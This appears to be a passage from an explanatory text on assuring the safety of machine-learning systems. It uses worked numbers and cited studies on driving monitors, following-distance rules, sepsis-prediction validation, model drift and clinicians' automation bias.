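A safety case for a car usually relies on safeguards that act while it drives. The most basic is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is designed to drive. The claims in the case apply only within this domain, so the car has to detect when it is about to leave it. This is easy for limits such as a map boundary or a top speed. Fog is harder because it obscures the view of the camera that has to detect it.

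The Simplex arrangement lets engineers use a controller they cannot fully verify. It has three parts: a complex controller that normally drives, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second. The simple controller might only brake in a straight line. The arrangement can be safe even if the complex controller is unreliable, provided the monitor switches to the simple controller in time to prevent a crash.

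Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller brakes at 6 m/s². Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres. If detecting the danger and applying the brakes take another 0.4 seconds, the car covers a further 8 metres, so the monitor must act when the obstacle is at least 41 metres away. If it acts at 35 metres, the car will hit the obstacle even if the simple controller works perfectly.

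Such a monitor usually depends on learned perception itself, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using layers of guards. The first guard may use some machine learning, and simpler or different systems guard it in turn, with conventional components in the last layer. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this with attempts to make the learned part trustworthy through careful training and testing, which is closer to what AMLAS does, and they think practical systems need some of both.

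### A following distance with a proof

A monitor also needs an exact boundary between safe and dangerous situations. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such boundaries called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They accept that no car can avoid every crash, since a car surrounded by others can do nothing if one swerves into it. They aim for a car that never *causes* a crash, and they wrote mathematical versions of common-sense rules such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

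For a car that follows another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero, if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers a worst case in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min.

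If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres during its response time and speeds up to 22 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 22²/8 = 60.5 metres, so it travels 81.5 metres in total. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is the difference, 56.5 metres.

The proof that the rule works goes step by step through time. If the rear car starts at a safe distance, it can hit the front car only after the distance becomes unsafe. At that moment the rule requires it to respond and brake, and the formula guarantees just enough room to stop. The car then waits or drives on from a safe state, and the same reasoning applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a version of this proof that a computer can check and also covers cars that approach each other head-on in one lane, where both must brake.

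The guarantee holds only if both cars stay within the limits the formula assumes. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and the rear car needs a gap of 61.5 metres. A cautious developer could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the safe distance would then be 81.5 metres. Even 56.5 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds at this speed, and other drivers would often move into it. Reducing the response time ρ to 0.5 s shortens the distance from 56.5 to about 40 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because the values determine what one driver may reasonably expect of another.

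The rule also fails if the software misjudges the distance to the car ahead. If the software puts that car 56.5 metres away when it is really at 50, it will calculate that the distance is just safe. In the worst case, the rear car then does exactly what the rule requires, needs 6.5 metres more than it has, and hits the stationary front car at about 7 m/s (26 km/h). An error in speed has the same effect. If the software estimates the front car's speed at 20 m/s when it is really 15, the safe distance is 67 metres, not 56.5. If the software doesn't detect the car at all, it can't calculate a safe distance.

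### Sensors, stopping and remote staff

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and address them with redundancy, so that at least two independent systems can detect any object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a rate of one death in a billion hours. Less driving is needed because the error rates of independent systems multiply, so two systems that each make a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours would both make one together about once in a billion hours. But this calculation assumes independence, which researchers did not find in the experiments with separately written programs, and heavy rain can weaken several kinds of sensor at once (a common-cause failure).

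More modestly, redundant sensors may still let a car reach a minimal risk condition if a camera fails. Stopping gently from 20 m/s, at 2 m/s², takes ten seconds and 100 metres, and the car has to sense the road ahead throughout. Designers therefore have to keep enough sensing, steering, braking and electrical power available after a fault to complete the stop. They also have to decide how the car should stop after each kind of fault. A car that has lost one radar may be able to drive to a side street, while one that has lost most of its vision may have to stop in its lane.

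Even a well-executed stop can be dangerous in fast traffic, so a safety case should count needless stops as hazards, as the SMIRK team did with ghost braking.

Many stops happen because the software cannot interpret the scene, even though nothing is broken, and remote assistance is meant for these. The car sends remote staff its camera views and a query, such as whether the road ahead is closed. In the usual design, the car's software still controls steering and braking and can reject a path proposed by staff if it would hit something, so a poor connection does not cause a loss of control. Remote staff cannot rescue a car from immediate danger, because a car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres in the five seconds a person might take to understand the scene.

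The car must therefore be safe while it waits for the remote assistant's answer, even if none comes because the network is down. The answer may also be wrong. The software can check a proposed path for obstacles, but it cannot easily check the answer to a question it could not resolve itself. One of the investigated driving failures involved a remote assistant's error in Austin. Designers can reduce this risk by asking narrow questions, showing the assistant enough of the scene, and keeping the car's own speed and distance limits in force after the reply.

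### Design safeguards in the clinic

In medicine, the intended use named in a product's authorisation serves as the operational design domain. Hawkins and colleagues add that developers of a cancer-screening system should record how closely a clinician will check its output, since requirements can be looser when a doctor reviews the output independently than when the system decides alone.

ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, requires the manufacturer to trace how each hazard could lead to harm and to estimate how likely and how severe that harm is. It also ranks remedies. If a mammogram model misses cancers on images from an unfamiliar scanner, the best remedy is a safer design, such as training the model on images from that scanner. The next best is a protective measure, such as software that rejects those images, and the weakest is a warning in the manual. The manufacturer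 then weighs the remaining risk against the medical benefit and keeps checking the estimates after the product is on sale.

An abstention threshold is a protective measure of this type. In a made-up example, software misreads 50 of 1,000 scans. If it hands its 200 least certain scans to a radiologist, and these include 30 of the errors, then 20 errors remain among the other 800 scans. The error rate on the scans it keeps falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent. The software was confident about the 20 remaining errors, so a stricter threshold may catch few of them while sending the radiologist many more scans. The right threshold depends on how many scans the radiologist can read carefully, so it can differ between two hospitals with the same software.

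Before release, a hospital can run the software silently on current patients, with nobody seeing the output. This reveals local errors and the number of alerts without exposing patients to bad advice. For rare diseases, a silent run takes a long time to collect enough cases. If 6 in 1,000 women screened have cancer, a clinic that screens 10,000 a year will see about 15 cancers in three months. Even if the software finds all 15, its true miss rate could be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A silent run also cannot show how clinicians will react to the output.

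After release, the hospital needs to be able to roll back to an earlier version of the software. To do this, it must keep that version and have a plan for working without the software during the rollback. Rollback undoes a bad update, but it does not help if the patients or scanners have changed, because the old version will receive the same new data.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin place such measures at five control points, one for each stage between a weakness in the data and harm to a patient. For each point, they also propose who should be responsible, what should trigger action and what the response should be.

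| Control point | Example measures | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and target | Missing data, disagreement over labels, patient groups represented | Unexplained shift, or too few patients from one group | Hold release; revise the data or target |
| Model output | Local accuracy, abstention rate, errors by group | Errors above the local limit, or a decline after an update | Restrict use, retest, roll back |
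| Clinicians' response | Wrong advice followed, overrides, time spent checking | Unsafe reliance or too many alerts | Redesign the workflow and retest |
| Effect on the service | Referrals, waiting times, access by group | Demand exceeds capacity | Change the threshold, add staff, narrow the use |
| Harm | Injuries and near misses per use | A serious or repeated event | Contain, report, correct or withdraw |

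The third and fourth points go beyond anything in the SMIRK case. Developers who follow AMLAS are meant to consider human supervision when they set requirements, but AMLAS covers only the learned component. The scheme for hospitals also measures whether people check the output and what happens to the waiting list. Sebin and Karaman Sebin leave every numerical limit to the hospital, which makes sense because staffing and patients vary so much. A hospital could therefore set a limit it knows it will meet, unless it fixes the number before seeing any results, as they recommend. They cite a 2026 review that found 77 governance frameworks for AI in health care organisations, many of them hard to apply.

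### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, who favours hazard analysis of the whole organisation, has objected to safety cases for more than a decade. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks safety engineers should try to show that the system is *unsafe*. A well-known precedent for her concern is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 concluded that the people who prepared it had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

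Bloomfield and Rushby argue that assurance means justifying a claim well enough that it is rational to believe it. In their approach, favourable evidence alone is not enough. Developers must also look for reasons why the claim might be false, record each one in the safety case, and then refute it, change the design or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable. A reviewer can reject a case that records no serious doubts, just as a reader might distrust a medical paper that reports no side effects.

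This answers part of the objection by making the search for faults a required step, but the people who want the product approved may still do the searching, and they can list only the doubts that occur to them. Under AMLAS, verification should be sufficiently independent of development, and more independent where the component is more critical. In the SMIRK project, the reviewers who inspected the requirements came from the organisations that had built the system. The mismatch between the 1 per cent in the requirement and the 3 per cent in the results table appeared in the published paper.

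Outsiders can find that mismatch because Borg and colleagues published both numbers. If a company releases only an outline of its safety case, outsiders cannot check it for similar mismatches, so an independent assessor with access to the full evidence would have to do so.

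## Tests on recorded data and in simulation

SMIRK's miss rates came from images its developers generated, and most published accuracy figures for learned systems come from similar tests. A tester runs the model on stored scans, old hospital records, recorded drives or simulated scenes, and compares each output with a known answer. This puts nobody at risk, and the tester can repeat it after every update. But nobody acts on the output, so the test cannot show whether a nurse would have ignored an alert or whether the driver behind would have braked in time.

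Stored data also differ from live data. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at two o'clock and the laboratory reports the result at three, but the hospital's database files it under two. A model tested on this record gets the result an hour before the ward staff did, so its warnings appear earlier than they could have in practice. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that changes in the timing of data can alter a model's performance when it goes live, and notes that most studies of how models' performance changes over time have used research datasets.

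### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag. Clinicians who receive an alert usually want to know how likely the flagged patient is to be ill. This probability, called the positive predictive value, depends on how common the illness is (its prevalence) as well as on the model.

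Take a model with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity, and 1,000 patients of whom 100 are ill. The model flags 80 of the ill patients and, by mistake, 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Of the 170 flagged patients, 80 are ill, so the predictive value is 47 per cent. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients are ill, the same model flags 16 of them and 98 healthy patients, and the predictive value falls to 14 per cent. The general formula is

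PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Test sets often contain a far higher share of ill patients than a clinic would see, because collecting enough of them at the clinic's usual rate would take too long. If half the patients in the test set are ill, this model's predictive value is 89 per cent. It would be much lower for alerts in a hospital where a far smaller share of patients are ill.

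Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the model classifies correctly, is even less useful for rare conditions. At 2 per cent prevalence, the model in the example classifies 898 of 1,000 patients correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would classify 980 correctly.

All these figures change if the hospital moves the alert threshold. Researchers therefore also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which covers every threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients. Doubling every patient's estimated risk would leave the AUC unchanged but ruin the model's calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk).

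### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the model before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom only 843, or 12 per cent, had sepsis. Doctors had already given many of those 843 timely antibiotics. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated in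 time, about one for every 38 patients it flagged.

The AUC was 0.63. According to Habib (2021), an editorial on the study, Epic and University of Colorado Health had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Much of the disagreement concerned what counts as sepsis and when it begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful to clinicians. Two tests of the same model can therefore give very different results because they define sepsis or its onset differently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

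Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Unlike the first, which used one fixed formula everywhere, it trains on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

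| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The second version was clearly better than the first, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and predictive values of 7 to 14 per cent on the same encounters. The table also shows how prevalence affects predictive value in real hospitals. MetroHealth had the best AUC and specificity, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

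The threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. Emory's threshold would have missed more cases in Michigan, and Michigan's would have caused more false alarms at Emory. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model performs better on sepsis already present when patients arrive at the emergency department than on sepsis that develops during a complicated stay. That would help to explain why it performed worst at the two specialist referral centres.

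Results also depend on the time window used for scoring. In the table, the model gets credit for an alert raised at any point before sepsis developed, even days before. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who gets an alert may want to know whether sepsis is likely in the next few hours. When Wong and colleagues scored each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 and sensitivity from 60 to 25 per cent. Staff there would have to check 69 alerts to find one case, compared with 8 when the model was scored over the whole hospital stay.

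This second test had a weakness that the 2021 test and other studies of sepsis largely shared. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order them can therefore help create the case it predicted. Also, if nobody treats a patient's sepsis, the model's failure to flag it does not count as a miss. The rate of sepsis at the four sites did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that alerts added few cases to the count but does not show how often the model missed untreated sepsis.

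By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Neither test measured whether the alerts save lives, because that requires a trial with patients.

### Models that age

A model that passes a local test may get worse later. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 because their pattern had changed so much.

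The largest study of such drift, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate who will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. It covered more than 5 million veterans a year and treated those with the top tenth of scores as high risk, as several of the agency's programmes do. The share of these high-risk veterans who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 18.3 per cent for the 2016 scores to 14.3 per cent for the 2020 scores, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. There was no significant drift before the pandemic.

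Over the same period, the share of veterans who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 3.8 to 3.0 per cent, which explains nearly all of the decline in predictive value. The model flags a tenth of the veterans, however many will become ill. In 2016 it caught about 48 per cent of those who were later admitted or died. If it had caught the same share in 2020, its predictive value would still have fallen to about 14.4 per cent.

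The model ranked veterans almost as well as before, so its AUC stayed stable. Anyone who monitored only the AUC or overall accuracy would have seen little wrong. The meaning of the outcome may also have changed, because some veterans who were ill enough to have gone to hospital in 2017 probably stayed at home during the pandemic. Some of the false positives in 2020 may therefore have been ill.

Drift can also affect decisions about the service. The agency tracks the share of its high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, and it uses the model to identify them. Of the flagged veterans who received this care, 61 per cent of those scored in 2018 were neither admitted nor died within 90 days, compared with 69 per cent of those scored in 2020. Some of these veterans may have needed the care anyway, but the agency's measure no longer covered the same kind of patient.

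Other models have also kept their ability to rank patients while losing calibration. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, researchers trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and left it unchanged for a simulated six years. Its average AUC, which measures how well it ranked patients by their likelihood of admission, was slightly higher than in training, at 0.875 against 0.860. But its predictions of how many beds the hospital would need were wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day, after being almost exact in training.

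### When retraining helps and when it hurts

A model whose performance has declined can be recalibrated, which adjusts the predicted risks but keeps the order of patients, or the whole model can be refitted to newer records. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, an unchanged model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, but only to 0.838 with weekly retraining. Monthly retraining did about as well and would give a hospital fewer new versions to check before use.

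Updating has also helped models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which such a model drifted unevenly and updating could improve it. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* reports more detailed results from the records of 141,696 patients. Models trained on data from 2010 and 2011 lost accuracy on patients from 2012 to 2017, and refitting them with newer data helped in nearly every case. Combining an old model with a new one worked better still. A model trained only on recent data may pick up chance patterns, because recent samples are often small.

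Refitting can help a model work at new hospitals as well as on later data. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a 2026 review, describes a model with only 20 variables that transferred moderately well to five Chinese hospitals and improved when refitted locally. The review concludes that simple models and local recalibration matter more for such transfers than sophisticated methods do.

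These studies replayed stored records, so the models never influenced anyone's treatment. Once a model is in use, retraining can make it worse. Suppose a model learns that a certain change in blood pressure often precedes death, and doctors act on its warnings and save many of those patients. In the next set of records, the same change looks much less dangerous because those patients were treated. A model retrained on these records will warn about the change less, although it is just as dangerous without treatment.

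Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. According to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, retraining a mortality model once reduced its specificity by 9 to 39 per cent, with sensitivity held at 90 per cent. The mortality model also lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity when the researchers built it after a kidney-injury model was already in use. The size of these simulated effects depends on how often doctors follow the advice and how well the treatment works, but they mean that a hospital should record which patients the model flagged and what clinicians did about it before using those patients' records for retraining.

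### A good score on the wrong target

The American algorithm that used past spending to find patients in need of extra care would have passed most of the tests described so far. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found in 2019 that it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. At the same risk score, Black patients had more chronic illnesses than white patients.

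The researchers could see this disparity only because they compared the scores with records of each patient's illnesses as well as with the bills. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those the programme selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

### Replaying fatal crashes

Driving software is often tested on reconstructions of real crashes. In 2021, Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers published simulations of fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where Waymo ran its driverless taxis. They reconstructed the paths and speeds of the vehicles in 72 crashes, then reran each crash with Waymo's software in place of one human driver at a time.

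The simulations tested the software in two roles. The initiator is the road user whose unexpected move led to the crash, such as a driver who ran a red light, and the responder is the one who had to react. No crash occurred in the 52 simulations where the software replaced the initiator. In the 39 where it replaced the responder, it avoided 82 per cent of the crashes and made another 10 per cent less severe. In the rest, another vehicle hit the software-driven car from behind, much as in the original crash.

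The first result is less impressive than it looks. If a drunk driver caused a crash by running a red light, replacing them with any sober driver who obeyed the signal would also have prevented it. The responder's role is a better test of skill, because someone else has already created the danger.

Both results come from a sample of crashes that human drivers had. Such a sample can show how many of those crashes the software would prevent, but it contains none of the crashes that only software would cause, and an estimate of the net effect on safety needs both. For example, a car that sometimes brakes hard for a plastic bag will never do so in reconstructed human crashes unless one of them includes a bag.

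### An attentive reference driver

A figure such as 82 per cent of crashes avoided needs to be compared with the share an alert person could have avoided. Waymo therefore built a model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, and ran this reference driver through reconstructed crashes in the responder's role. In results from 2022, Waymo's software prevented 75 per cent of the crashes, compared with 62.5 per cent for the reference driver, and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, compared with 84 per cent. There were at most 39 responder scenarios, so the difference in crashes prevented is fewer than five crashes.

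This is a stricter standard than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired or looking at a phone. But the result depends on how quickly the modelled driver responds. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears 46 metres ahead, and every driver brakes at 8 m/s², which stops the car 25 metres after braking begins.

| Response time | Distance before braking | Result |
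|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 m | Stops 11 m short |
| 1.0 s | 20 m | Stops 1 m short |
| 1.2 s | 24 m | Hits at 25 km/h |
| 2.0 s | 40 m | Hits at 63 km/h |

A developer that gives the reference driver a response time of 1.2 seconds can report that its software prevented a crash that an attentive person would have had, even though the reference driver would also have prevented it with a response time of 1.0 second. Response times also vary with the situation, since people brake sooner for a car that is already stationary than for one that might pull out. The fairest approach is to set the response times from data on human drivers before running the software, and to publish them. Waymo has published its method, but it scored its own product, and outsiders cannot run the software.

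### From the simulator to the road

When engineers test new software by replaying a recorded drive, the other vehicles can't react to what it does. If the new software brakes half a second earlier than the old version did, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and may drive straight through the test car. Engineers can replace the recorded car with a simulated driver who reacts, but the result then depends on how realistic that driver is. If simulated drivers always give way, software that cuts in aggressively will look safe.

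The sensors add a second source of error. Many simulations skip the cameras and radar and give the planning software the position of every object. Developers can then run millions of scenes with little computing power, but they cannot find out that low sun would have hidden a pedestrian from the cameras. Simulating the images as well tests more of the system, provided that artificial glare and rain cause the same errors as real glare and rain.

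Researchers can test whether a simulator predicts real performance. In 2020, Kadian, Truong and colleagues ran the same robot navigation programs in a real room and in a simulated copy of it. At first, success in the simulation was hardly related to success in the real room, with a correlation of 0.18. Some programs had learned to slide along the simulated walls after bumping into them, which is not possible with real walls. After the researchers adjusted the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.84.

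These were slow robots in one room, so the figures do not carry over to cars, but the method does. A developer can stage the same cut-in fifty times on a test track and fifty times in the simulator, and compare how close the cars come. If the distances are consistently larger in the simulator, it is too optimistic, and the developer can measure by how much. But nobody can stage fatal crashes with real people, so the simulator is hardest to check for the events that matter most. Crash rates on public roads provide a further check, but only once the software is carrying passengers.

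### How well monitors and abstention do

Monitors recognise unfamiliar inputs better when those inputs differ more from the training data. A monitor for a chest X-ray model will usually flag a knee X-ray. It is much more likely to accept a chest X-ray from a new scanner, which looks almost normal but may still cause the model to make errors. OpenOOD, a public benchmark for image monitors revised in 2023, tests the two cases separately. On a large collection of everyday photographs, the better methods reached AUCs of roughly 0.95 for images that were very different from the training data, but only about 0.8 for new categories that resembled the old ones.

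Low prevalence can also make most of a monitor's warnings false. Suppose 1 camera image in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 images, it rejects 9 or 10 correctly and about 500 by mistake, so fewer than 2 warnings in 100 are justified. At ten images a second, a car would get a false warning every two seconds on average. Designers could make the car react only after several warnings in a row, but successive images are nearly identical, so a monitor that is wrong about one will often be wrong about the next.

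Hospitals can also monitor a model's inputs as a group. This is quicker than waiting for outcomes, which take 90 days for the veterans' model and can take years for a missed cancer. But a change in the inputs does not always mean that the predictions have got worse, and when they have, it does not always explain why. Kolla and colleagues found that 19 of the inputs to the veterans' model had shifted markedly, including telehealth use and office visits. When they retrained the model without the suspect inputs, it drifted just as much.

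Epic's second sepsis model has a simple abstention rule. During a patient's first hour, the model's scores are unreliable if the laboratory has not yet reported a blood count, so in the 2026 test the researchers ignored them on Epic's advice. The drawback is that the rule can miss early cases. Patients who developed sepsis within that hour, whom the researchers also left out, made up 10 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory and 30 per cent in Michigan.

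The reported 60 per cent sensitivity therefore applies only to patients with a usable score. If those without one count as missed, sensitivity falls to 54 per cent at Emory and 42 per cent in Michigan. These figures may be too low, because doctors probably already suspected an infection in many patients who met the criteria so soon after arriving. But a hospital that relies on the model needs another way to find the patients without a usable score, and it cannot learn how many there are from a test report that gives only the accuracy for patients with one.

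## Experiments on people who supervise or use the systems

Most learned systems depend on people at some point. For example, doctors have to find the patients that Epic's sepsis model cannot score. How much protection people add depends on how often they notice the software's errors. Researchers cannot measure this from stored records, so they knowingly show people wrong advice and count how many follow it.

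### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They gave written cases with chest X-rays to 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each patient had acute respiratory failure, and the clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was contributing to it. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's ratings. For three of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. According to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older.

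Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73 per cent of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3. If these effects were the same in a hospital, a model that misled clinicians in more than about one case in five would lower their accuracy overall.

Half the clinicians also saw a heat map marking the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Regulators had recommended such explanations to help clinicians spot faulty reasoning. Some of the maps highlighted low bone density, which is common in old age and has nothing to do with pneumonia. Accuracy with the biased models still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw the maps. That was 2.3 points less than the fall without them, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

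Heat maps also added little to a good model's predictions. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

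Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects in 2023, when they asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

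| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the figure needed to calculate how well two safeguards work together. The software was wrong on 30 per cent of the later mammograms. If the inexperienced radiologists had been wrong a fifth of the time whatever the software suggested, both would have been wrong on about 6 mammograms in 100. At the rate in the table, both would be wrong on about 24. Part of the gap between the columns arises because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, but the size of that part is unknown because they did not read the same images unaided.

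Experience protected readers better from AI errors in an experiment on brain aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers assess 20 scans with and without AI. When the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23 per cent of ratings, down from 63 per cent without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63 per cent of ratings both with and without AI, but that result rests on only 30 ratings in each condition.

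Clinicians also change their minds for good reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists who changed a rating after seeing AI output gave two reasons about equally often: it had helped them see something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI, and becoming more confident without looking at the image again does not check the software.

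Clinicians working from written cases cannot examine the patient or ask a colleague, and their mistakes harm nobody. The AI system's errors are also far more common than in a product fit for sale, which may make participants more suspicious than they would be on a ward. Disease can also be more common than in practice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used one cancer for every healthy examination to study how such a high prevalence affects radiologists. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer.

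These effects may therefore differ in size in practice, but clinicians follow wrong advice there too. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a machine had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent the patient was given unnecessary drugs. Harmful advice also reached the final notes in Kenya's clinics.

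### Alerts that lose their effect

Clinicians may respond less well to alerts after receiving many in a day. This is called alert fatigue, and it was a problem long before machine learning. In 2017, Ancker and colleagues reported that clinicians' likelihood of accepting a conventional reminder in an electronic health record fell by 30 per cent for each additional reminder they received about the same patient's visit.

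Colonoscopy is a good setting to test for the same effect with AI. The doctor withdraws a camera through the bowel while software highlights possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026) compared 880 colonoscopies with AI and 820 without it at a Montreal hospital, based on where each fell in the doctor's day.

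| Place in the day | Adenomas found without AI | Adenomas found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First to third | 39.4% | 49.9% |
| Fourth to seventh | 40.9% | 39.9% |

The software seemed to help a lot in the morning and not at all later in the day. Detection without AI stayed steady all day, so ordinary tiredness does not explain this well. Huang and colleagues inferred alert fatigue from the detection rates but did not report how often doctors ignored a prompt, so Sebin and Karaman Sebin overstate the finding when they cite the study as showing "declining responsiveness".

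Other causes are possible, because nobody randomly assigned patients to a time of day. For example, patients with a higher risk of adenomas may have had earlier appointments on days when doctors used AI, or the doctors who did many procedures in a day may have differed from those who did three. A study could separate these explanations by randomising the order of patients and recording the doctor's response to each prompt.

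False prompts may contribute to the problem. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* covered about 3,000 patients. Both systems detected every polyp in the study when assessed on their own, but only the one with the lower false-positive rate, 0.6 per cent, led doctors to find significantly more adenomas than they did without AI. A buyer who compared only sensitivity would have seen no difference between the systems, though they could also differ in other ways that affect doctors.

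### Does AI erode doctors' skills?

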